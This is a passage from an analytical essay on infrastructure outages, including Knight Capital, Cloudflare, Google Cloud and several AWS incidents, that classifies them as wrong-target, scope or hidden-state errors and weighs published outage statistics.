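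At 08:42, engineers found the cause in the record of recent deployments. Four minutes later they tried to switch the Gateway back on, but the internal tool they needed depended on R2. They had to find a team with lower-level access. That team started work at 08:57, and service recovered at 09:13. More than half of the outage came after Cloudflare knew what was wrong. As at Amazon, a scope error started the outage and a dependency that nobody had allowed for made it harder to handle, though Amazon's dependency mainly affected its status page, while Cloudflare's delayed the repair.

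### One format for small and large targets

Atlassian's case is the clearest example. A script called an API to delete whatever a list of IDs referred to. The instruction looks the same whether the IDs belong to apps or to sites, so colleagues reading the script had no obvious sign of a problem. At Cloudflare, the same action could disable either a fraudster's product or a service that all R2 customers relied on. The format of Amazon's input is unknown, but AWS admitted that its tool "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly", so it evidently accepted the large removal as readily as a small one.

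One general delete function is less work to write and maintain than a separate function for every kind of object, and it causes no trouble as long as the IDs are right. But the command doesn't specify what kind of object the operator means to delete. Atlassian's engineers wanted to delete apps, but their request didn't specify that, so the API could not detect a mismatch and reported no error.

An empty selector can cause the same problem in a more extreme form. Lorin Hochstein (2026) wrote in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that he had seen several failures in his career in which someone left the limiting condition out of a query, so it matched everything. A familiar example is a database command without the WHERE clause that would restrict it to certain rows.

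Cloudflare had written a program to remove customers' blocks of internet addresses when customers asked, a job its staff had been doing by hand. The program was meant to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion. In *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain that the program sent the name of the condition, `pending_delete`, without a value. The server treated the empty value as no condition and returned every block, and the program started deleting them. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. By then about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, had gone offline. Full recovery came just over six hours after the outage began.

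This case is on the border between a scope error and an ordinary software bug, because nobody typed the request that night. The programmer had tried to limit the request, and the code visibly included a condition to do so, which makes the error harder to spot than a missing condition. Colleagues reviewed and tested the change, but they concentrated on the steps a customer would follow, not on what the program would do when it ran by itself.

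### What a preview would have shown

The natural way to apply the one-check test to a scope error is to preview the objects the command would affect. Whether the preview would help depends on what it includes.

| Outage | Meant to select | Selected | Would a count have looked wrong? | Would a list of names and types have looked wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, 2017 | A few servers in a billing-related subsystem | A larger set, including servers for index and placement | Probably | Probably |
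| Atlassian, 2022 | The Insight app on 883 sites | The 883 sites | No | Yes |
| Cloudflare R2, February 2025 | One bucket or web address | The R2 Gateway | No | Yes |
| Cloudflare addresses, February 2026 | Blocks awaiting deletion | All customers' blocks | Probably | Yes |

Counting the selected objects would not have caught the mistake at Atlassian, because the count was 883 whether they were apps or sites. It would not have helped in Cloudflare's R2 outage either, where the staff member meant to disable one thing and disabled one. In both cases each selected object was larger than intended, and only a description of each object would have revealed that.

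Showing the IDs would not have been enough either, because Atlassian's reviewers could see them in the script and did not notice that they were site IDs. A useful preview would have had to look up each ID and display something like "entire site" and the customer's name. Atlassian's systems must have held that information, since the API deleted the right kind of object for each ID.

Marking items for deletion first could have served as a rougher preview. Information Age (2022) suggested that this might have let Atlassian's teams notice they were about to delete entire sites. Unlike a read-only preview, marking changes the system, and it would have helped only if someone had checked the marked items before they were permanently deleted.

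All four outages pass the one-check test for scope, though Amazon's is less certain because so little is known about the tool. None of these previews would have shown how long recovery would take. A list of servers would have shown Amazon's engineer which subsystems were about to lose capacity, but not that restarting the index would take more than three hours. AWS would have had to rehearse a full restart to learn that, because it had not done one at anything like that size.

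The equivalent facts at Atlassian and Cloudflare were easier to find, though a preview would not have shown them. Atlassian's recovery staff could have said that they had no procedure for restoring hundreds of sites. At Cloudflare, tracing the administration tool's dependencies would have shown that it relied on R2.

An engineer who saw index servers on the list would have stopped even without knowing how long a restart takes. Recovery time matters earlier, when a company decides which commands need a preview or a limit. AWS had treated removing servers as routine since S3's launch. It changed its tool only after the outage, making it remove servers more slowly and block removals that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

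## How does a routine change become dangerous because of unseen state?

A list of the selected servers would probably have stopped Amazon's engineer in 2017, but it would not have helped Knight Capital, whose orders went to the servers it intended. Knight's launch was dangerous because of how one server would handle the orders, which depended on changes Knight had made in 2003, 2005 and 2012.

### Nine years of changes at Knight

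Knight's eight servers ran SMARS, a program that sent orders to stock exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS received each customer's order as a *parent* order and filled it by sending one or more *child* orders, depending on where shares were available.

In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. When Power Peg was in use, a function counted the shares traded for each parent order, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS, so Power Peg would no longer have stopped when an order was full. Nobody noticed the fault because Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

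The SEC did partly explain why Knight moved the function, contrary to a complaint by John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). Later in its order, the SEC says that Knight wanted to use the count in another application. The missing test is easier to understand given that the engineers were working on something the company needed, and the feature they broke had been out of use for two years.

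The New York Stock Exchange planned to start the Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new SMARS code for the program. To switch that code on, it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg in the same update, so on an updated server the flag would switch on only the new code.

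The SEC did not say why Knight reused an old flag. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account based partly on what insiders said, the order format had no room for another flag. The account's details may be unreliable, because the story is "second- or third-hand" and differs from the SEC's on basic facts, such as the number of servers (ten in the account, eight in the SEC's version).

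Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time over successive days, and the technician missed one.

### One order on two servers

Suppose a customer wanted to buy 500 shares through the new scheme. The size is invented, but the steps follow the SEC's findings.

| Step | Updated server | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| The parent order arrives with the flag set to "yes" | The flag switches on the new code | The flag switches on Power Peg |
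| The server sends child orders | As many as it needs to buy 500 shares | A continuous stream in rapid sequence |
| The first 500 shares arrive | The server stops | The old code has no working count, so the server continues |
| Outcome | The customer has 500 shares | The customer has 500 shares, and Knight owns all the rest |

Another part of Knight's order system registered that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS. The surplus trades matched no customer's order, so they collected in a holding account called the 33 Account.

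### What 45 minutes cost

Power Peg processed 212 small parent orders from customers in about 45 minutes, producing over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 89,000 trades and 8.8 million shares a minute, or nearly 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares per order on average.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74 stocks, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of just over $10 million for each minute of the outage. The final loss depended on the prices Knight got when it later closed the positions.

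When the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen did not show account limits, so anyone watching had to know that this account's limit was $2 million. The screen also fell behind and became inaccurate in heavy trading. Knight had no automatic cut-off tied to the account, so SMARS kept trading while staff tried to work out what was happening.

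### The 97 emails

Knight had also received orders for the scheme that morning that were meant to trade before the market opened at 9:30. Between about 8:01 and 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The missed installation had caused these errors, so the emails began naming the faulty feature almost an hour and a half before the market opened.

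Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault.

Reading the 97 emails might not have been enough, because Power Peg was supposed to be "disabled". Someone who remembered its retirement could have taken the message as confirmation. A more suspicious reader would have asked why a feature Knight had stopped using nine years earlier was producing errors on the morning of a launch. Allspaw asked whether the SEC's paragraph would read differently if there had been one email, or 10,000, and whether Knight's staff had received such emails before and trusted them. The SEC did not publish this background. If staff received similar messages every day, they could easily have ignored another 97.

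### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still had the Power Peg code, so flagged orders now activated it there too.

Going back to the previous version is a common response when trouble follows a new release, and Allspaw thought it unsurprising that Knight tried it. The old version had run for years without this problem, but Knight was not using Power Peg during those years, so presumably no orders carried its flag. On 1 August, flagged orders were arriving constantly. Going back would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped those orders.

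The removal was itself a hidden-state error. The staff changed the servers they meant to change, but the old code was faulty and the new code was safe. The change would have helped if the reverse had been true.

Comparing the servers could have revealed this, because the seven with the new code were handling their orders correctly. An engineer who saw that all the surplus orders came from the eighth would have had good reason to leave the others alone. But Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, engineers had traced the fault to SMARS when they decided to go back to the old version, but the account doesn't mention anyone tracing it to a particular server.

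The SEC did not say when the staff removed the code, or how the 212 orders were divided between the eighth server and the other seven. Readers therefore cannot work out from the SEC's order how much of the loss the repair caused.

### Why "stale code on one server" is incomplete

Knight's failed repair made the old code active again on seven more servers, which immediately made them dangerous too. The missed installation was therefore only one way to expose the problem, which is one reason to doubt the usual short explanation that Knight left stale code on one server.

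The old code did this much harm only because Knight had also reused its flag and its counting function no longer worked. If Knight had chosen a new flag in 2012, Power Peg would have stayed dormant on the eighth server, as it had since 2003. If the counting function had still worked, Power Peg would have run but stopped when each parent order was full. Knight would then have mishandled some small orders, a much smaller problem than trading 1.9 million shares for each of them. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, neither the flag nor the broken count would have mattered, and the eighth server might have rejected the flagged orders or treated them as ordinary ones.

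*The Knight Capital Disaster* instead describes the count as a very high ceiling unrelated to the size of a customer's order. If that is right, a working count would have limited the damage less. The SEC's description is more reliable because it came from an investigation.

When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, it named "two critical technology missteps", the 2005 move and the 2012 installation, but left out the reused flag. Without that flag, the server missed during the installation would not have run the broken feature.

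Each of these latent conditions looked harmless to someone who did not know about the others. An engineer choosing a flag in 2012 could reasonably think an old one was free, since the update would delete the code that used it. The technician could copy the files without knowing about the flag or the count. Nobody had to be unusually careless, although the SEC still thought Knight should have had procedures to catch such problems.

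### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Knight's dormant code had been unused for nine years, but new code that no one has seen run can be just as dangerous. Google Cloud had such an outage in 2025. Requests to its services depend on a program called Service Control, which runs checks such as whether the customer is within its quota. On 29 May, Google added code to Service Control for additional quota checks.

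Google installed the new version region by region so that a fault would appear in one place before reaching the rest. However, the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the rollout. Google explained this in its full incident report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database tables that Service Control reads. Google applies quotas globally, so it copied the change to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value and had no error handling for it, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

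Google found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had a "red button", a switch for turning it off, and engineers had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. Recovery in one of them, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. An AI prediction service did not fully recover until 6:18 p.m., according to Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's updates from that day.

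In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) compared such code to a land mine that nobody trips during the rollout. Knight had also installed its code in stages and had no trouble until the launch brought real orders with the flag. A gradual rollout limits the damage from code that fails from the start, but it doesn't test how the code handles inputs that have not arrived yet.

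Google said it would have caught the fault in staging if it had used a feature flag to turn on the new checks for a few internal projects first. Hochstein asked how Google could know this, when the fault had taken two weeks to appear in production. His doubt seems justified, because turning the code on gradually would have helped only if someone had also made a policy change with blank fields while few projects were using the code.

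This is a less clear case of hidden-state error than Knight's, because the policy change was itself faulty. With working software, a few blank fields would probably have affected only the quotas they concerned, but the state of Service Control turned them into a worldwide outage. Whether anyone held a false belief at the time is also unclear. In a short preliminary report, Google (2025) blamed an "invalid automated quota update", but in the full report it dropped the word "automated" and said that it had since frozen manual policy changes. If a program made the update, the false belief belonged to whoever had assumed that Service Control could handle anything the program sent.

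### Amazon DynamoDB, 19 October 2025

As far as the published accounts show, nobody at Knight or Google checked the relevant state before the harmful step. Four months after Google's outage, an Amazon program did check the relevant state, but the check did not help.

DynamoDB is a database service run by AWS. Other programs find it by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. Automated software constantly updates DynamoDB's DNS records as AWS adds servers or loses them to faults. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program called the Planner regularly produces a plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic at each of the service's endpoints, or points of access. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They work independently in different zones, so that one can continue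 if another fails.

Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one applied before it. It then works through the endpoints one by one. This normally takes little time. On the night of 19 October, the following happened (the plan numbers are invented):

1. Enactor A checked that plan 100 was newer than the last plan applied, which it was, and began applying it. Unusual delays forced it to keep retrying on several endpoints.
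2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor B took up plan 150 and quickly applied it to every endpoint.
4. Enactor B then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than 150.
5. At the same time, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced plan 150 with plan 100.
6. The clean-up deleted plan 100 because it was so old, which removed every address for the main endpoint.

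From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region got an empty record. Deleting the plan in use had also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a newer plan and people had to repair it by hand. They identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

Replacing plan 150 was a mistake, but probably not a disastrous one, since plan 100 still listed addresses. The disaster came from deleting plan 100 while DynamoDB was using it. Cloudflare's engineers had made a similar error in March 2025, when they deleted a credential that production still needed. In both cases, whoever designed or ran the deletion assumed the item was no longer in use because it was old.

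The lost records led to a much longer outage in EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers. An EC2 management program keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it through regular checks, which depend on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, many leases expired. When DynamoDB came back, the program had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before it could finish, and it queued more attempts. AWS had no established procedure for this and, as with S3 in 2017, learned how hard the recovery was only when it had to carry one out. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the program's hosts, which emptied the queues. New virtual servers did not launch normally again until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the DNS repair.

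### When a check goes out of date

Enactor A's check compared the right things and gave the right result, but that result was no longer true when the Enactor acted on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can arise whenever something else can change the system between a check and the action that depends on it.

Checking again before each endpoint would have shortened the gap, but another Enactor could still have applied a newer plan just after the check. To close the gap, AWS would have to combine the comparison and the replacement into one step that nothing can interrupt, such as "replace the current plan only if it is older than this one". According to AWS, each Enactor already replaced an endpoint's plan in a single transaction, but it compared the plans' ages before that transaction began. AWS promised to fix the fault and add protection against incorrect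 plans before turning the automation back on, but gave no details.

A check can also be wrong even when it is up to date. Later in the same outage, AWS's load balancers began failing their health checks, which test whether a server can take traffic, even though some of the servers were healthy. The system that ran the checks had brought new virtual servers into use before their network settings fully arrived, so tests involving them could fail for that reason alone. The automation removed working capacity because of the failed tests, put it back when the next test passed, and then removed it again. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic response that was taking whole zones out of service.

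Knight may also have had a stale check. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, one server was down for maintenance during the update, so the installation script could not connect to it, skipped it without a warning, and reported success. The server later came back with the old code. The SEC's order does not contain this explanation. If it is true, a comparison of all the running servers right after the update would have found no differences, and would have found the old code only after the missing server returned.

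A better-documented loss at Knight also came from out-of-date information. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery rehearsal. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and made some changes to that trading system. The SEC found that Knight still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

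### Applying the one-check test

The Knight case passes the test if the check compares the code on all eight servers just before the launch. Checking only the eighth server might not have been enough, since its code was the same as the week before and it was running normally. The person checking would have needed to know which version it should be running.

Allspaw would object to this use of the case. He argued that listing what people failed to do cannot explain an accident, because it leaves out why their actions made sense at the time. He wanted to know why the technician was confident that all eight servers had the new code. This criticism is fair if the one-check test is used to explain the outage. If a script had reported success, the technician had no obvious reason to look for further confirmation. But the test is only meant to show whether the danger was visible, which it was at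 Knight.

One of Allspaw's readers, signing as JC, replied that at least some of Knight's failures could be judged without hindsight, because the SEC had already required brokers in 2010 to put controls on orders before they reached the market. Allspaw answered that the rule asked for "appropriate" controls, and that ten trading firms would give ten different views of what that meant. JC's argument is strong for trading limits, which the rule specifically covered, but much weaker for comparing software versions.

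Read-only checks would have had more mixed results in Google's outage. Comparing software versions would have found nothing wrong, because every region had the intended code. Reading the policy change would have revealed the blank fields, and a careful reader could have stopped the change because nobody intended them. But reading it would not have shown that the blanks could crash Service Control everywhere. To discover that, Google would have had to test the new code on a policy with missing values. If the update was automated, a program would have had to read the policy change.

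DynamoDB passes only if the check comes immediately before the change to the endpoint, when it would have shown that plan 150 was already in place. The Enactor instead checked before it started applying the plan, which was too early. Before the deletion, the useful check would have been whether any endpoint was still using plan 100. Even that could have missed the danger, because the clean-up began at the same time as Enactor A put the old plan back. A check made a moment too soon would have found plan 150 in use, and the clean-up would have deleted plan 100 anyway.

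## What share of outages involve a wrong target or hidden state?

The GitLab, Knight and DynamoDB outages were chosen as clear examples, so they can't show how common these errors are. No large study of outages appears to count wrong-target, scope or hidden-state errors directly. Researchers usually sort outages by what failed or what was happening at the time, with categories such as "network" or "upgrade", and a command sent to the wrong machine could fall under almost any of them. The nearest published figures come from a survey of public outage reports and from Facebook's internal records.

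### 597 outages in the news

*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) draws on news stories and postmortems about 597 unplanned outages between 2009 and 2015 at 32 popular internet services, including Gmail, Netflix and Amazon's cloud. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage, and they could assign it more than one cause.

The public reports gave no identifiable cause for 355 of the outages, or 59%. The paper assigns a total of 340 cause labels to the other 242. It presents its percentages as shares of outages, but they are shares of those 340 labels. Dividing by the 242 outages instead gives higher figures.

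| Category | Outages | Share of the 340 labels | Share of the 242 outages with a known cause | A case that resembles one of the three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 54 | 16% | 22% | A faulty script reinstalled live machines that held data in use |
| Misconfiguration | 34 | 10% | 14% | A service added capacity but kept an old limit on its load |
| Traffic load | 31 | 9% | 13% | Switching off scheduled jobs caused an unexpected surge |
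| Human error | 14 | 4% | 6% | An operator turned on a setting for the wrong kind of storage server |

The 4% attributed to human error is neither a minimum nor a maximum for wrong-target errors. It includes other kinds of error, such as a slow recovery by on-call staff who had too little training for a particular power failure. It also leaves out many errors that people probably made. If a report gave only "a configuration problem" as the cause, the researchers labelled it as misconfiguration and did not guess whether a person or a bug was responsible. The script that reinstalled live machines is counted under upgrades, although the damage is much the same as if an engineer had typed the command. Gunawi and colleagues comment that automation reduces human errors but moves some errors into the automation itself.

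The other categories also mix wrong-target and hidden-state errors with other faults. Some upgrades failed because of hidden state, when the new software was sound but something in the live system was unexpected. Others failed because the new software had bugs. A misconfiguration might be a good setting applied to the wrong server, or it might be a bad setting.

The storage-server case comes from a 2014 outage of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Engineers had tested a setting on the servers for "table" storage, but the operator then enabled it on the servers for "blob" storage. The researchers labelled this outage an upgrade, a misconfiguration, a human error and a bug. All four labels are reasonable, but none records that the setting went to the wrong group of servers.

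Another Azure outage, in December 2012, looks more like a hidden-state error. An operator returned some repaired storage servers to service without turning on the protection that marked them as holding data, and the system reformatted them. Returning a repaired server to service is normally harmless, as is reformatting an empty one.

About 35% of the outages with a known cause have at least one of the labels upgrade, misconfiguration and human error, counting each outage once. (The paper gives the overlap between each pair of labels but not among all three, so the figure could be between 34% and 36%.) Many wrong-target and hidden-state errors are probably in this group. But 35% is not an estimate of how common they are, because nobody has checked how many of these outages involve such an error, and some outages labeled load or bugs may involve one too.

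The 355 unexplained outages make the uncertainty much larger. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 242 explained outages fitted the pattern. The share among all 597 could then range from 20%, if none of the unexplained outages fitted, to 80%, if all of them did.

### Facebook's network

A company's internal records don't depend on news coverage, though they usually include only one or a few services. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (Meza, 2018) analysed thousands of network incidents inside Facebook's data centres between 2011 and 2018. The engineers who wrote the incident reports had to choose a cause for each incident, but they could choose "undetermined".

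| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Undetermined | 29% |
| Maintenance | 17% |
| Hardware | 13% |
| Misconfiguration | 13% |
| Bugs | 12% |
| Accidents | 11% |
| Capacity planning | 5% |

Of these categories, "accidents" comes closest to counting wrong-target errors. Meza defines accidents as unintended actions, giving the example of disconnecting or restarting the wrong network device. But 11% is not the share of wrong-target errors, because pulling out a cable by mistake while reaching for something else would presumably also count as an accident. An engineer who sent a good configuration to the wrong switch might instead have chosen "misconfiguration", and one who upgraded a switch without knowing that its backup was down might have chosen "maintenance".

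Many of the undetermined incidents were brief and isolated, and the engineers described only the symptoms. Some could also have been unnoticed mistakes. For instance, restarting the wrong switch can cause a short interruption that ends before anyone investigates.

An incident could count towards several causes, yet the shares add up to exactly 100%. Either few incidents had more than one cause, or the figures are shares of causes rather than of incidents, as in the study of public outages. Meza also warns that engineers can choose the wrong category.

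The figures also vary a lot between companies. Meza compares Facebook's 13% for misconfiguration with two earlier studies of network failures, which found 9% and 38%. Meza suspects that working practices explain much of the difference, since Facebook reviewed every configuration change and usually tried it on a few devices first. If so, no single share applies to every company. When a company gets better at preventing misconfiguration, other causes will make up a larger percentage of its outages, even if they happen no more often.

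Facebook's records also omit most of the harmless mistakes. They cover network problems that affected software, and Meza notes that spare devices and automatic repairs keep many network failures from affecting it. If an engineer disconnects the wrong switch and another switch takes over, the mistake may never appear in the data.

### How one wrong target gets four labels

An Amazon outage in April 2011 shows how these categories can hide a fairly clear wrong-target error. The outage affected Elastic Block Store (EBS), which provides virtual disks for the servers that customers rent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) describes it in unusual detail.

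EBS kept copies of each disk on several storage servers, which communicated over a main network, with a smaller network as backup. At 12:47 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April, AWS began an upgrade of the main network in one availability zone, a physically separate part of a region. A standard step is to move traffic from one of the main network's routers to another, but this time the traffic went to the backup network, which could not carry it. Many storage servers lost contact with each other over both networks at once.

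AWS reversed the change, but that set off a second problem. A storage server that loses contact with a copy treats the copy as lost and searches for space to make a new one, which normally takes milliseconds. This time, many servers searched at once and soon used up the free space, and many kept searching in a loop. The searches also triggered a rare bug that crashed some servers, which left more disks in need of new copies.

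About 13% of the disks in the zone stopped working. Engineers had to move spare servers from other parts of the region and install them by hand, and recovery took more than three days. AWS could not restore 0.07% of the zone's disks to a consistent state.

Moving the traffic to the other main router would have done no harm, so this was a wrong-target error. Hidden state then made the damage much worse, because AWS did not know how much spare space EBS would need to recover from a failure of this size. AWS said afterwards that it now understood this.

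Gunawi and colleagues cite this outage in their discussions of human error, misconfiguration, traffic load and bugs. Each description is accurate, but their cause table doesn't show that the trouble began with traffic going to the wrong network.

### A small count of Amazon's outages

The published categories don't separate wrong-target and hidden-state errors, so the only way to count them is to read and classify accounts of individual outages. AWS's public summaries are suitable because most explain in detail what happened. AWS lists 18, from April 2011 to October 2025. It promises to publish one after any problem with "broad and significant customer impact" that makes a significant percentage of management requests fail, affects a significant percentage of a service, or involves a total power failure or a significant network failure.

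The sorting below uses the two questions from the start: would the command have done harm on its intended target, and would it have done harm if the system had been in the state people believed it was in? Amazon did not assign these labels. The strict total includes only outages that began with a command or another deliberate operation, such as installing software. The broad total also includes outages in which software acted on its own and encountered a state its designers had not expected.

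Two of these events have not come up yet. One is an outage of Kinesis, a service that collects streams of data for other programs, on 30 July 2024. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia*, it began with a routine software deployment to one cell, a self-contained part of the service:

1. The deployment took servers out of service for updating, and a management program moved their work to other servers in the cell.
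2. The program divided the work mainly by the amount of data involved. This cell had a very large number of "shards", or slices of data streams, that carried hardly any data, so the program gave far too many of them to a few servers.
3. Each server regularly reported the status of all its shards. The overloaded servers' reports became too big to arrive on time and held up reports from other servers.
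4. The program concluded that healthy servers were unhealthy and moved their shards as well.
5. All this moving eventually overloaded a part of the system that sets up secure connections, and customers' requests began to fail.

The deployment began at 9:09 a.m. Pacific time, but the failures didn't start until 2:45 p.m. The new management software was not at fault. AWS had been running it in many other cells for months without trouble, but none of them had this mix of work. This counts as a hidden-state error because the same deployment would have been harmless in a cell like the others.

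The other is the 13 June 2023 outage of Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on request. According to AWS, Lambda was automatically adding servers for a normal daily rise in traffic when one cell grew larger than any had before. At that size, a dormant bug made Lambda reserve computing capacity for requests without fully using it. Engineers found the bug within 37 minutes of the first errors and got around it by making the cell smaller again. Nobody had given a command, so this outage counts only toward the broad total.

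| Event | Label | Reason | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBS, April 2011 | Wrong-target error | Traffic went to the backup network instead of another main router | Yes | Yes |
| Several services in Ireland's region (EU West), August 2011 | None | The power supply failed | No | No |
| Several services in US East, June 2012 | None | Power failed in a storm, and so did backup generators | No | No |
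| Load balancing, December 2012 | Probably a wrong-target error | A maintenance process ran on production records by mistake | Yes | Yes |
| S3, February 2017 | Scope error | A command removed more servers than intended | Yes | Yes |
| Lambda, June 2023 | Hidden state, no command | Automatic growth set off a dormant bug | No | Yes |
| Kinesis, July 2024 | Hidden-state error | A routine deployment reached a cell with an unusual mix of work | Yes | Yes |
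| DynamoDB, October 2025 | Hidden state, no command | Software deleted a plan that was still in use | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | | **4** | **6** |

Gunawi and colleagues report the causes of the two power failures. They date the European one to 2011, but AWS dates it to 2014 in its list.

These eight outages are not a random sample of the 18, because the S3, load-balancing and DynamoDB outages were included as already known good examples. A percentage would therefore be misleading, and the table can't be used to estimate how many of the other ten involved a wrong target or hidden state.

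It still shows how much the total depends on the definition. The strict total is four, but it would be three if the Kinesis outage counted as an ordinary bug in the management program. That view is reasonable because AWS has changed the system to handle such a mix of work better. AWS also did not say whether a person or a schedule started the deployment. The load-balancing outage may have been a scope error instead of a wrong-target error, but this would not change the total.

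A more serious weakness of the broad total is that its definition fits almost any software failure. A program does something it has done many times, but this time the system is in a state that its designers did not allow for. This is partly why the total includes every event in the table except the power failures, and it means the definition does little to distinguish some software failures from others. The strict total is more informative, though it leaves out automated mistakes like DynamoDB's that would clearly count if a person had made them.

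### Outages that nobody publishes

All these counts depend on what companies choose to record or publish, so a less open company would look more reliable than an open one with the same problems. One social network in the study of public outages averaged 23 outages a year, far more than any other service. Gunawi and colleagues attribute this to the company's openness, because most of the reports of its outages came from its own press releases.

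Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Uptime Archive*, tried to reduce this bias by combining companies' status pages with user reports and, for some online games, player counts. They note that companies rarely report all their failures publicly. Users miss some too. When GitHub, which hosts software projects, failed on 13 July 2020, its staff began investigating at 4:06 a.m. UTC, but user reports came in only as people started work in the morning. If GitHub had fixed the problem sooner, users might not have reported it.

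User reports can help show that an outage happened, but they are little use for classifying it by cause, because a user who can't open a page has no way of knowing whether an engineer chose the wrong server.

Even the companies' own reports often leave out the cause. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) looked for detailed incident reports from nine cloud-based services to build *CloudIR-Bench*, a test of how well AI models diagnose outages. They rejected CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud because most of their reports gave too little detail about causes and repairs. They praised AWS's summaries but left them out because there were only 17 at the time. Many reports from the remaining five services contained little more than a statement that the company had fixed the problem.

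Causes are probably not missing from outage reports at random, so the gaps could bias the estimate. A company might leave out an embarrassing mistake, which would make these errors look rarer than they are. But a dramatic mistake, such as deleting the wrong database, might attract so much attention that the company has to explain it, while a routine hardware fault gets one line. That would make these errors look more common than they are. We can't tell from the published studies which effect is larger.

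People can also disagree about the labels. In *CloudIR-Bench*, two people independently picked out the passage in each report that described the cause. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they scored about 0.9 for Microsoft's and Google's reports but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub's and Atlassian's. Deciding what an engineer believed before typing a command is harder than finding a stated cause, because many reports don't mention it, so the labels in the Amazon table would probably get a lower score.

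### Hindsight and root causes

The safety researchers Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker have a deeper objection to counts of this kind. Both have argued against blaming accidents on "human error" and against looking for a single root cause. They think a serious accident in a complex system requires several things to go wrong together. Like Allspaw on Knight, they hold that the operator's actions usually made sense at the time, and that investigators single out those actions because they already know the outcome.

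Under a common definition, which Meza uses, a root cause is something without which the failure would not have occurred. By that definition, Knight Capital's outage had at least three root causes: the reused flag, the trade count that no longer worked, and the server that the technician missed. A researcher who can record only one of these in a table has to choose which to emphasise.

AWS is often careful about how it describes the causes of outages. It blamed the 2011 EBS outage on "several root causes interacting with one another", not only on the traffic that went to the wrong network. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) calls a small addition of capacity the "trigger, though not root cause" of that outage. A study that counts triggers and one that counts root causes could correctly put the Kinesis outage in different categories.

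The objection is convincing against any claim that a certain percentage of outages are the operator's fault. It is weaker against a count of wrong-target errors, because such a count doesn't have to identify a root cause. In the EBS outage, traffic went to the wrong network, however much the shortage of space and the rare bug also contributed. A company that counted such events could learn how often checking the target would have interrupted the sequence of events, or whether these errors became rarer after it changed its tools, without deciding who was to blame.

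The objection applies more strongly to hidden-state errors because, as with the one-check test, people often learn which fact mattered only from the outage. In the 2024 Kinesis outage, that fact was the number of shards with hardly any data. There were also unchecked facts in every deployment that went well, but nobody wrote a report about them.

### Why a share of outages is not a risk

None of the studies discussed here includes the times when someone acted without checking the state and no outage followed. A complete set of outage reports would be enough to calculate what share of outages involved hidden state, but calculating how likely an outage is when someone acts without checking would also require those uneventful cases.

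Engineers probably complete operations like these without an outage very often. Removing servers was routine for S3's engineers, and AWS described the EBS network change as part of its normal scaling work. AWS has not published how many times either operation went well. If S3's engineers had removed servers 1,000 times before the 2017 outage, the operation was much riskier than if they had done it a million times, but the outage report would be the same in both cases.

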